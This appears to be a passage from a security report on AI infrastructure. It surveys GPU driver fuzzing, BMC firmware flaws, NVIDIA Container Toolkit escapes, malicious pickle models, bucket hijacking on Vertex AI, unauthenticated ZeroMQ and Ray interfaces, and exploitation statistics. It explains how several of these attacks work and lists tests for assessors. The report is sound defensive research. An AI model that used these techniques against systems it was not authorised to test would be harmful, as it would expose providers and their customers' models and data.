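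Coverage shows which code a fuzzer has reached, but not whether that code is safe. Suppose a driver copies *n* bytes into a 64-byte buffer without checking *n*. An input with *n* = 10 covers the code and causes no error. The copy overflows only when *n* is greater than 64, and coverage doesn't steer the fuzzer toward larger values, because they reach no new code. A fuzzer could therefore cover every block in the driver and still miss this bug, so a run that finds no bugs doesn't prove that none remain.

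The results also depend on the hardware and programs used. Jung and colleagues ran their tests on consumer NVIDIA cards with a website showing an aquarium and a program that draws fractals, so a language model might put the driver into states they never tested. They also left out attacks from a hijacked GPU, partly because an IOMMU can contain those attacks. GPUBreach later got past the IOMMU by exploiting a driver flaw that a hijacked GPU can trigger. To find such bugs, a fuzzer would have to corrupt the GPU's messages as well as the program's commands.

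*Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) presents a fuzzer that tests whole CUDA programs, because a fuzzer that tests a single GPU function may pass it values that the rest of the program never would, and so report false bugs. cuFuzz also combines coverage from the CPU and the GPU, since code on either side can contain the error.

GraphicsFuzz, an older tool, tested how drivers handle graphics programs and found bugs in every combination of GPU and driver that its developers tried. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that one bug let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung phone. Google later turned such bugs into tests that Android drivers must pass. Its engineers also looked for driver code that existing tests never reached and added hundreds of tests for it.

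### Firmware on the server board

Board firmware often comes from a supplier that neither the server's owner nor the GPU maker controls. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security researchers examined BMC firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use. They had no source code and worked from a copy of the firmware taken from a device. They found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

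Some of the mistakes were basic. When someone tried to log in, the firmware compared the username with the real one character by character and stopped at the first difference. A guess with more correct characters at the start took slightly longer to reject, so the researchers could work out valid usernames from the response times. The firmware also copied input of any length into a fixed-size buffer, which let an attacker run code before logging in. This flaw was easy to exploit because the firmware lacked standard defences, such as placing programs at random locations in memory.

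The researchers then used the BMC's remote screen and keyboard to change the server's start-up settings, and gained access to the operating system without a password. They also showed that the BMC could switch off Secure Boot by writing to the chip that stores the server's boot settings. NVIDIA's DGX H100 AI servers rely on BMCs, and the company issued CVEs so that affected customers could act without waiting for AMI's.

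A separate flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware let an attacker skip the login, as the firmware security company Eclypsium reported in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*. Greenbone, another security company, explains that the firmware accepted an IP address as proof of identity, which a sender can often fake. The Hacker News (2025) reports a CVSS severity score of 10.0, the maximum. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by June 2025, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*.

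Secure boot should at least stop an intruder from installing altered BMC firmware. It starts from a root of trust, a component that the rest of the system relies on to make the first check. But Supermicro, a server maker, has had repeated trouble with the code that checks new firmware. In January 2025 it patched a flaw that could let an attacker install a malicious version. Ivanov (2025), of the security company Binarly, reports that his colleagues found a way round the patch, as well as a similar flaw in other Supermicro products that bypassed the root of trust. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports that the fix for the second flaw was also incomplete. An assessor should therefore try variations of the original attack on the repaired version.

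### Independent firmware reviews

Cloud companies used to commission their own audits of the same devices and keep the results private. In 2023, Microsoft and Google set up a common programme called S.A.F.E. with the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data centre designs. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023) explains that an approved outside company reviews the firmware and issues a short report that any buyer can read. AMD's MI300X, a GPU for AI, was among the first products in the programme.

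Each review starts with a threat model. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe three levels of testing, each of which includes the ones before it:

| Scope | What reviewers examine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flaws in a single component | Reading the code that handles commands and encryption |
| 2 | Interaction between components | One device had an unclear boundary between its main system and a new TEE |
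| 3 | Resistance to physical attack | Fault injection showed that bypassing a device's secure boot was plausible |

The vendor then fixes the problems, and the reviewers test the fixes, which can reveal more flaws. When NCC Group (2023) reviewed Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data centre chips, two consultants spent 30 person-days on the main assessment. They found another flaw while retesting, and the developers fixed it within the week.

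The vendor decides whether to publish the short report, so a missing report could mean that the vendor never had a review or disliked the result. Kondziela and colleagues stress that the review is not pass or fail. But the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* page describes reviewed devices as "approved" and offers vendors a logo, which a buyer could easily mistake for a guarantee.

The approval also covers only one version of the firmware on one product. AMI announced that its MegaRAC Community Edition had completed a review in 2024, but the flaw that let attackers skip the login was in a different edition, MegaRAC SPx. A buyer should compare the exact version in the report with the one on the server. For a new release, the vendor can ask for a shorter review that focuses on the changes.

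### AI tools and low-level code

There is little public data on how much AI tools sped up the discovery of driver and firmware flaws in 2026. NVIDIA credits one vulnerability, CVE-2025-33250, to three Tencent researchers and an automated discovery engine called Atuin. The credit doesn't show whether the flaw was in a driver, how much of the work the engine did or how many false reports it produced.

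Counting such credits wouldn't give a reliable rate either. A researcher who finds a driver bug with a language model may not mention the model, and the number of reports also rises when more people look. A fairer test would be to give an AI tool and an ordinary fuzzer the same driver version and the same budget, then count the confirmed bugs each finds.

Repair is easier to measure. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* asked language models to fix known Linux kernel bugs. Using the same simple agent, GPT-4o wrote 24 patches that failed to compile, while GPT-5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.1 each wrote 15. Current models are much stronger, so these results are of little use in judging them. A patch that compiles may still leave the flaw open, as Supermicro's human-written fixes did, so testers need to try to break every patch, whether a person or a model wrote it.

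## Vulnerability research on containers, clouds and model-serving code

Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz wanted to know whether customers who share a GPU could use it to reach each other's models and prompts. They began with NVIDIA's kernel modules, then came across the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the GPU. They put the GPU work aside because the toolkit looked like a quicker way to the same data.

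### What the toolkit does

The toolkit supplies the hooks that give a container its GPU devices. They run partway through the container's start-up:

1. Docker, or a similar program, writes a description of the new container. The description includes settings from the customer's image, the package of files from which the container starts.
2. The toolkit adds its hooks to the description.
3. A program called runc prepares the container's files and runs the hooks on the host as root.
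4. The hooks put the GPU devices and driver libraries into the container.
5. Then runc applies the remaining restrictions and starts the customer's program.

The hooks therefore handle the customer's files with full privileges before many of the container's restrictions take effect, so an attacker only has to supply the image.

### A path that changed after the check

CUDA forward compatibility lets a container use a newer version of CUDA than the host's driver supports. The container brings extra libraries, and the toolkit mounts them (makes them appear) in the folder where programs look for libraries. In 2024, Wiz found that the toolkit checked that all the paths stayed inside the container, then mounted them one at a time. The first mount could replace the folder that held the second file, so a path that had passed the check as an ordinary file could become a link to the host's root folder.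 When the toolkit followed that link, the host's whole file system appeared inside the container.

This flaw, CVE-2024-0132, let the container read the host's files but not change them. But the container could also command Docker on the host to start a second container with full privileges. The flaw exposed the host's files even under gVisor, a Google product that isolates containers more strictly, although the last step of the attack needed changes on some versions of Linux.

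Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* explains that NVIDIA's September 2024 fix was incomplete. Huawei researcher Yupeng (2025) also described a way to bypass it in *CVE-2025-23359*. Version 1.17.4 of the toolkit fixed both flaws and stopped mounting the container's compatibility libraries by default.

### Settings that reached a privileged program

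NVIDIA's *Release Notes* show that the next version, 1.17.5, restored the compatibility feature through a new hook. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, NVIDIA chose a type of hook that inherits environment variables from the container image unless they are set explicitly, and NVIDIA had not set them.

An image could therefore use the same variable as in the WhatsApp flaw to make the hook load extra code. The hook started in the container's own folder, so that code could come from the image, and it ran as root on the host. Wiz demonstrated this flaw, CVE-2025-23266, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA rated it critical. The attacker didn't have to corrupt memory or exploit a race condition, and the image needed only three lines of instructions.

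*NVIDIA Container Escape CVE 2025-23266 (aka NVIDIAEscape)*, by the independent developer kidbomb, reproduces the attack and examines the fix in version 1.17.8. Each hook now has its own list of variables instead of inheriting the image's. The list contains a single debugging switch, which is all the release notes mention. An administrator who read them without NVIDIA's separate security bulletin would have seen no urgent reason to update.

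The toolkit has had at least six flaws of this general kind:

| Flaw | What went wrong | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | A path could change between the check and its use | 1.16.2 (incomplete) |
| CVE-2024-0134 | Links created during start-up could lead out of the container | 1.17.0 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | An attacker could get round the first fix | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A privileged hook inherited the image's settings | 1.17.8 |
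| CVE-2025-23267 | Another hook followed links planted in the image | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Something could again change between a check and its use | 1.19.1 |

The last entry, from Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260*, is the same class of mistake as the first, about two years later. Fixing the flaws one at a time hasn't removed their common source, a program that runs as root and processes untrusted input, so an assessor should expect a seventh.

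Switching modes didn't reliably help either. The toolkit can also describe GPUs to the container engine through a standard called CDI, and this mode avoided the code behind CVE-2024-0132. But according to CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), a copy of NVIDIA's bulletin, versions before 1.17.5 had the 2025 flaws only in CDI mode.

### One escape in several clouds

Wiz then tried to exploit CVE-2024-0132 as an ordinary customer of companies that run containers on GPUs, and reports that all the major AI platforms it tested were susceptible. The results varied widely. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025) describe a minor impact at one provider, an intrusion that alerted the defenders at another and a complete takeover at a third. A summary of their talk identifies Microsoft's Azure as the provider where they reached no other customer's data.

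*Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, the slides from a later talk (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025), gives more detail on the other two. On Replicate, which runs customers' models, the host held the password to a central database that queued work for many customers. An attacker with that password could have accessed public and private prompts and answers and interfered with them.

On DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the host held credentials for a Kubernetes cluster of more than 700 machines. The slides list customers' secrets, source code and models as accessible. The only secret shown being fetched appears to belong to the researchers' own test container.

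All three providers had the same container vulnerability. The damage at Replicate and DigitalOcean came from what each provider had left on the host, which providers can change without waiting for NVIDIA.

### Why a model counts as code

An attacker on these services can often submit a malicious model instead of a suspicious program. Many Python models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the instructions can call functions. Normally these functions assemble tables of numbers, but a malicious file can call one that runs a command while the file is loading, before the program can inspect the object.

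In 2024, Wiz altered a copy of the small language model GPT-2 in this way and uploaded it to Hugging Face as a private model. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and marked dangerous ones, but still ran them because many users depended on the format. The altered model answered ordinary questions as usual but ran a command when it received a chosen keyword.

The researchers could query an Amazon service from inside the model's container. This service provides each machine with its identity, and they used the host's identity to obtain secrets from the cluster. Wiz says these secrets could have given access to other customers' models, but doesn't describe opening any.

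Hugging Face's Spaces service, which hosts customers' applications, isolated running applications well but not the process that built them. By putting their code in an application's build instructions, the researchers reached an internal store of container images that also served other customers. They could have read or overwritten any image in it. Testing only the running service would have missed this weakness.

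Replicate also had a network vulnerability that year. The company packages each model as a whole container, so a customer's model can include any program. A trusted process called the director runs beside each model, gives it work and communicates with the rest of Replicate. *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, by nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke of Replicate, explains that the model and the director shared a network connection and that the director's traffic wasn't encrypted. A malicious model could therefore have read the director's passwords in transit.

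Replicate already knew that this traffic needed encryption but had postponed the work because it believed the network isolated the traffic from models. Replicate removed the models' low-level network privileges within a day of speaking to Wiz, about two weeks after the first report, and encrypted the traffic later that month. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaw. These repairs wouldn't have stopped the container escape, which didn't require listening to the network.

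Training jobs are also code. In 2024, Wiz started from an ordinary training job on SAP AI Core and reached customers' files and cloud credentials. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a custom job on Google's Vertex AI ran under a service identity with far more permissions than it needed, including access to all the customer's cloud storage.

### A model swapped in transit

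In 2026, Unit 42 found a way to attack a Vertex AI customer without any access to that customer's account. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* traces the flaw to the Python library that customers use to upload models. If the customer didn't name a storage bucket, the library generated a name from the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud. The library checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it.

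An attacker who created the bucket first would therefore receive the victim's model. Google's service came to collect the model about two and a half seconds after the upload. Unit 42's automatic function replaced the file in under one and a half:

| Time after upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 seconds | The customer's genuine model arrives in the attacker's bucket |
| 0.8 seconds | The attacker's function notices it |
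| 1.4 seconds | The function replaces it with a malicious pickle file |
| 2.5 seconds | Google's service reads the replacement |

When the customer deployed the model, the attacker's code ran and sent out the serving container's access token. Unit 42 used this token to read another deployment's model, including its trained weights, and could also list the names of the victim's database tables. These deployments were in Unit 42's test environment, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could have reached a third company's models.

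The attack worked only if the victim had not used the default bucket in that region before and had not chosen another. Unit 42 confirmed the flaw in two versions of the library. Google added a random part to the bucket name on 31 March and a check of the bucket's owner on 15 April. It had already fixed a similar flaw in another part of Vertex AI in February.

Unit 42 used a language model to search the code for places where a customer's details determined the name of a cloud resource. It says analysis that once took days is now much faster, but gives no measurements.

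### Serving frameworks and copied mistakes

Many serving frameworks pass data between their processes with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step. If the connection has no authentication, anyone who can reach it can send a malicious pickle and run code on the server.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the company found this vulnerability in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in several other frameworks. Developers had copied the code between projects, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in the SGLang framework begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular's Max Server uses code from both.

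| Framework | Response, as Oligo Security reported it |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a data-only format |
| vLLM | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender has a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve (a research project) | No fix |

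These repairs aren't equally strong. A data-only format removes the problem. A key blocks unauthorized senders, but if the framework still unpickles messages, anyone who steals the key can run code. A new default doesn't protect an operator who chose to keep the old engine, so an assessor needs to know which engine is running as well as the version number.

The usual way of tracking flaws also misses copied code. A CVE is tied to a product, so a scanner that looks for vLLM's CVE won't report the same lines in SGLang. Searching the source code for the unsafe function finds both copies.

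Wiz also found a different flaw in NVIDIA's Triton in 2025. A very large request caused an error message that revealed the name of a private memory area used by Triton's own processes. Triton also let clients name a memory area for exchanging data, and it didn't check whether the area was theirs. An attacker could name the private area, change its contents and then run code on the server. Vertex AI's library had much the same flaw with buckets, because it accepted a bucket's name without checking who owned the bucket.

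### How many systems were at risk?

Wiz, Oligo Security, Palo Alto Networks and Trend Micro all sell security products, and several of these reports recommend the company's own product for finding or blocking the flaw. This gives the companies a reason to make a problem look widespread. Their accounts of how a flaw works are harder to exaggerate because others can check them. An outsider reproduced CVE-2025-23266, Replicate publicly confirmed its flaw, and NVIDIA and Google changed their code.

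The estimates of how many systems are affected deserve more doubt. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw* (2025) repeats Wiz's figure that CVE-2025-23266 affected 37 per cent of cloud environments. A stranger could have taken over only a smaller share, because the attacker needs to get an image onto the machine. A company that builds all its own images is in much less danger than a service that accepts them from customers. Wiz advises giving priority to patching hosts that run untrusted or public images.

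Some machines with a vulnerable version may not have been open to this attack because of their configuration. To reproduce the attack on version 1.17.7, kidbomb selected a compatibility mode that, according to NVIDIA, isn't the default in that version. Red Hat similarly says in *CVE-2025-23267* that its AI product was unaffected by the related flaw because of the mode and version it uses.

Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet and says some clearly belonged to production inference servers. But its scan identified them by ZeroMQ's greeting, and plenty of software unrelated to AI also uses ZeroMQ. The scan doesn't show how many of those servers would unpickle a message from an unknown sender.

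There is also little sign that attackers used the toolkit flaw early on. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) includes an entry by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made the entry a day after Wiz published, so it does not cover the months that followed.

### What assessors now test

After both toolkit flaws, Wiz advised operators to assume that containers will fail and to put at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, between tenants. An assessor can test this without a new exploit if the operator gives them root access to the host of a test container, as if an escape had already succeeded. The assessor then records which other customers' data and which credentials they can reach.

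On the law firms' server, a container escape would give Birch control of everything, since Ash, Birch and the model share one kernel. If each firm had a virtual machine, the same escape would give Birch control of only its own virtual machine, but the operator would have to divide the GPU in hardware or buy a second one. A cluster-wide password inside Birch's virtual machine, like the one on DigitalOcean's host, would undo much of the benefit of separating the firms.

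Virtual machines don't protect against a swapped model or an open messaging port, so other tests have become routine. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, senyuuri's handbook for testers, starts its list of techniques for AI clouds with model files that run code. The tests below follow from the cases above.

| Test | Result that should worry the operator |
|---|---|
| Upload a model that creates a harmless marker file when it loads | The file appears, or the scanner gives a warning and the service loads the model anyway |
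| From a model's container, try to reach the cloud's identity service, the image store and the task queue | Any of them answers |
| Repeat this from the build step | The build step can reach more than the running model can |
| Connect to the framework's internal ports from another tenant's container | The port accepts a message without authentication |
| List what the model's service identity may read | It can open other models or the customer's whole storage |
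| Create the default bucket in a second test account before the first upload | The upload goes to the wrong account |

The usual remedy for the first result is safetensors, a format that stores the weights as plain numbers and contains no executable code. It protects only the weights, so a service like Replicate, which accepts a whole container with each model, still has to treat the customer's upload as a hostile program.

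Assessors also need to repeat these tests after routine updates. A server running version 1.17.4 of NVIDIA's toolkit in what was then the default mode had the fixes for the 2024 flaws and wasn't vulnerable to CVE-2025-23266, but updating it to 1.17.5 made it vulnerable.

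## What incidents, scans and vulnerability records show

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes criminals who took over AI clusters on several continents by using a feature as its developers had designed it. In these attacks, the best documented on AI clusters, the criminals didn't need a container escape or a driver flaw.

### The attacks on Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI jobs across many machines. It accepts jobs through an interface that requires no password, because its developers expect operators to keep it on a closed network. Anyone who can reach the interface can run code on those machines. The weakness is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's developers dispute that it is a flaw, so operators have no fixed version to install.

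Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo Security, which first reported attacks through this interface in March 2024. In November 2025 they found a new group using it in four steps:

1. The attackers sent a small test job to many addresses. Any cluster that ran the job contacted a server that the attackers were watching.
2. On those clusters, they submitted a job that made Ray's own scheduler run their code on every machine.
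3. The code installed cryptocurrency mining software and fetched updates every 15 minutes.
4. The hijacked machines searched for other exposed Ray clusters.

The main loss was computing time. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also took a password that gave them full control of a company's production database.

The attackers could have taken much more, including the weights of private models held on some machines and a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets connected to one server. Lumelsky and Elbaz show that the attackers could reach these files, but not that they copied them.

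Oligo's researchers could follow the campaign because Ray's open dashboards displayed the attackers' jobs and the attackers kept their code in a public repository. This method would miss a quieter intruder in a private cluster. Even these attackers hid some of their activity. On one cluster, 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory were in use while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle.

### Gateways, workflow tools and packages

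Other attackers have targeted tools that hold credentials for many services. LiteLLM, for example, is a gateway that passes a company's requests to different model providers and stores the keys for them. The security company Brandefense describes attacks in which intruders steal keys from LiteLLM and two similar tools, RAGFlow and Kestra.

FoxxeLabs' *Critical AI Infrastructure Under Attack* reports that attackers also compromised LiteLLM itself through badly configured GitHub Actions workflows, which build and release software automatically. Like the PyTorch attack of 2022, this was a supply-chain attack, so a customer could secure its own servers properly and still install the attackers' code.

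*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, partly by running real vulnerable machines as decoys. Intruders broke into the Langflow decoys through two software flaws. They collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to reach other systems.

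| Target | Entry point | Layer reached | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray clusters | Job interface open to the internet | Every machine in the cluster, some with root access | Computing time and a database password |
| LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra | Flaws in the gateway or workflow software | The tool and its stored secrets | Keys for model providers |
| LiteLLM's own releases | Misconfigured build automation | Build pipeline | Integrity of the software |
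| Langflow decoys | Two software flaws | The server, with attempts to go further | Credentials and computing time |

None of these cases includes a confirmed theft of weights. Thieves may mostly want things they can sell quickly, such as keys and computing time. Or they may have taken weights without the owners noticing, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

### From publication to the first attack

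Decoys can also show how soon attackers use a newly published flaw. On 21 April 2026, GitHub published an advisory about LMDeploy, a serving framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Users can send the framework an image's web address, and it fetched any address without checking whether that address was on the operator's internal network.

The security company Sysdig set up a vulnerable LMDeploy server shortly afterwards. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory. The attacker made ten requests in eight minutes, first trying to reach the cloud service that gives a machine its credentials, and then a Redis database on the server. Later the attacker tried a function that disconnects servers working together on inference, and finally looked for a MySQL database and other internal services.

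The 12-hour figure depends on when the clock starts:

| Event | Time (UTC) | Time until the recorded attack |
|---|---|---|
| LMDeploy's developers publish an advisory on their project page | 18 April, 15:09 | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| The US vulnerability database creates an entry | 20 April, 21:16 | 30 hours 19 minutes |
| The advisory appears in GitHub's main list | 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |

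Sysdig chose the last event because advisories on project pages are hard to search. This is reasonable, but an attacker who followed LMDeploy closely had three extra days. The decoy didn't exist during those days, so it couldn't have recorded an earlier attack. Sysdig saw its first attack twelve and a half hours after the last event, but the first attack anywhere may have come sooner.

Attackers were similarly fast in two other cases. They exploited a flaw in Langflow within 20 hours, according to SecurityBuzz's *AI Pipeline Code Flaw Exposes Patch Cycle Times*, and one in Marimo, a Python notebook server, in 9 hours and 41 minutes, according to the security blog infosecge. Nobody had published working attack code for LMDeploy or Langflow when the attacks on them began. Sysdig argues that attackers can now get an exploit by giving a language model a detailed advisory. That is plausible, though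 the requests to the decoy don't show how the attacker prepared them.

These are also the cases that a security company would choose to write about. Garrity looked at all 495 vulnerabilities for which VulnCheck first recorded exploitation in the first half of 2026. Attackers had started exploiting 116 of them on or before the day the vulnerability was published. The median delay between publication and exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

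Companies take a median of 43 days to install a fix, up from 32, according to Tenable's summary of Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. A company at that median would patch more than half of the vulnerabilities in VulnCheck's list in time but would patch LMDeploy far too late. An operator can't count on patching a serving framework within 12 hours, so it is safer to keep the framework off the internet and limit which internal addresses it can contact.

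Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* found that attackers had adapted their tools to the internals of each AI service that Wiz imitated with decoys. They ran code through exposed servers that connect models to outside tools, sent prompt injections whose results they couldn't see, and took credentials from memory. However, a decoy has no valuable weights and often no other tenants to spy on, so it can miss attackers who are looking for those.

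### Counting exposed machines

Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of Oligo's first study. They also call the growth tenfold, which doesn't quite match these figures because it would mean at least 20,000 servers at the start. Some of the servers are decoys run by other researchers.

A scan also can't easily show how many of the servers would accept a stranger's job, because testing this directly means submitting one and running code on someone else's machine without permission. The count is therefore better evidence that many operators ignore the developers' advice than it is of how many clusters an attacker could take over.

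The published number for BMCs is much smaller. Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability* reports that researchers had found more than 1,000 servers with AMI's MegaRAC management software exposed online by March 2025. This count probably understates the danger, because most data centres keep their BMCs on a separate management network, which is invisible from the internet but open to an intruder who has broken into a machine connected to it.

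### Which flaws are on CISA's list

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. On 25 June 2025 it added CVE-2024-54085, the flaw that lets an attacker skip the login in AMI's BMC firmware, because it had evidence of active exploitation (CISA, 2025). Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says this was the first BMC vulnerability in the catalogue. The flaw affects servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*.

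A listing shows that somebody used the flaw against a real system, but not how many victims there were or whether any of them ran AI workloads.

| Flaw | Component | On CISA's list? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-54085 | AMI MegaRAC BMC firmware | Yes, since 25 June 2025 |
| CVE-2026-39987 | Marimo notebook server | Yes, since 23 April 2026 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | LiteLLM gateway | Yes, since 8 June 2026 |
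| CVE-2026-33626 | LMDeploy serving framework | Not when Sysdig reported the attack in April 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027 | Langflow | Not when Garrity reported the attacks |

The dates for Marimo and LiteLLM come from infosecge and Brandefense.

An assessor shouldn't treat absence from CISA's list as a sign of safety. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities, and only 12 of those were on the list. Garrity counts 28 vulnerabilities in AI products among the 495, and the decoys recorded attacks on 10 of them. A third of the 495 were in website software, mostly WordPress plugins.

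WordPress's share is large partly because some companies specialise in WordPress security. Two of them, Patchstack and Wordfence, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495 vulnerabilities. None of the six most frequent first reporters specialises in GPUs or server firmware.

Some weaknesses, such as malicious packages and open storage buckets, don't get CVEs, so they are missing from vulnerability records. The security company Mondoo counted 192,742 malicious packages in 2025, four times the number of CVEs, although nearly three quarters of the packages appeared in November.

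Counting NVIDIA's security bulletins by component would also be misleading. One bulletin can cover several flaws, as with the two that NVIDIA fixed in version 1.17.8 of its container toolkit. Outsiders can read the open kernel driver but not most of the GPU's firmware, so a low count for firmware may only mean that few people have examined it.

### The surge of 2026

The number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck figures reported in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives VulnCheck's exact count as 100,222 on 13 November and a rival count as 97,664 the next morning. VulnCheck had listed 1,363 vulnerabilities as newly exploited during the year, about 1.4 per cent of the total.

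VulnCheck calculates the 1.4 per cent by dividing the number of vulnerabilities newly listed as exploited in 2026 by the number newly published that year. The first number includes older vulnerabilities, such as one published in 2024 that attackers first used in 2026, and leaves out any published in 2026 that attackers first use later. The percentage is therefore not the share of vulnerabilities published in 2026 that attackers used.

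The number of published vulnerabilities can also rise without any change in the danger. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that GitHub and VulnCheck have added records for old vulnerabilities. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers. For this reason, the website Zero Day Clock shows published and exploited vulnerabilities side by side but does not calculate a ratio between them.

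The absolute numbers are more informative. VulnCheck recorded 884 newly exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025, and by mid-November 2026 that year's count was already 54 per cent higher. Most of the growth came after June. If VulnCheck counted the same way all year, it added about 80 a month in the first half and about 190 a month from July to mid-November. At mid-year, Garrity found that the number of exploited vulnerabilities was growing much more slowly than the number published, but the later figures suggest that it then roughly kept pace.

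Other estimates of the growth in exploitation disagree. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that vulnerability publications rose by 105 per cent in a year, while additions to CISA's list rose by 37 per cent. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100 per cent. Since CISA's list omits most of the attacks on VulnCheck's decoys, 37 per cent could easily be too low.

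Microsoft published 1,415 vulnerabilities in its October monthly update, compared with about 100 a month before June. Attackers had exploited only one of the 1,415 by release day, though they may have exploited others since.

VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searches. The credits in vulnerability records support a much smaller share. By mid-year, Garrity could find only 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI tools, against a half-year total of around 35,000, though many researchers probably use AI without mentioning it. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3 per cent. Garrity considers this close to the overall 1.4 per cent, but the two figures aren't really comparable, because only the 1.3 per cent is a true share of one group of vulnerabilities.

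### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

Real attackers mostly got in through open interfaces, stolen credentials and flaws in serving software. Weak credentials accounted for 47.1 per cent of cloud incidents and misconfiguration for 29.4 per cent, according to Google figures quoted by Mondoo. None of the incidents above involved Rowhammer on a GPU, a device on the memory bus or a timing attack on another tenant's model, and these attacks have no publicly confirmed victims outside the laboratory.

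Perhaps criminals rarely use attacks like Rowhammer because they have easier options. A Rowhammer attack needs the right kind of card and a way to run code on it, and it gives control of one server. The group that attacked Ray gained control of more than a thousand machines by submitting a job. Miners also have no use for another tenant's secrets. This convincingly explains the behavior of criminals who want computing time or keys, and it fits the attack-tree rule that a system is only as hard to attack as its easiest route.

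It is much less convincing when the attacker is a state that wants a particular company's weights. That attacker would choose a method that leaves no trace, even if it cost more. Eclypsium points out that a BMC runs outside the operating system, so the usual security software can't detect an intruder there. An attacker who times their own memory reads changes nothing on the victim's machine. On a card without error correction, a flipped bit produces no error report, and the operator may notice only that a model has started giving bad answers.

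The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that no attacks happened if defenders would rarely notice one. Suppose there were ten such attacks last year. If defenders had a 50 per cent chance of noticing each one, the chance of their missing all ten would be 0.5^10, or about 0.1 per cent. If they had a 1 per cent chance, it would be 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent. Nobody has measured the chance of noticing a hardware attack, but it is probably low, because the Ray attackers hid even ordinary mining from a dashboard.

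Attacks on low layers can sometimes be noticed. An attack on the AMI flaw arrives over the network, where other equipment can record it. But a Rowhammer attack runs inside a job the tenant is allowed to submit, and the network traffic would look normal.

Cloud companies could find out more by keeping the right records:

| Attack | Record | Sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer on a GPU | Memory errors, with the card and tenant for each | Errors follow one tenant from card to card |
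| Altered BMC firmware | Firmware hashes read by a separate chip | A hash that matches no official release |
| Stolen attestation key | The processor's identity in each attestation report | A processor that the operator doesn't own |
| Device on the memory bus | Unplanned restarts and openings of the server case | An opening that matches no repair order |
| Reading another tenant's memory | Fake credentials stored only in that memory | Somebody tries to use one |

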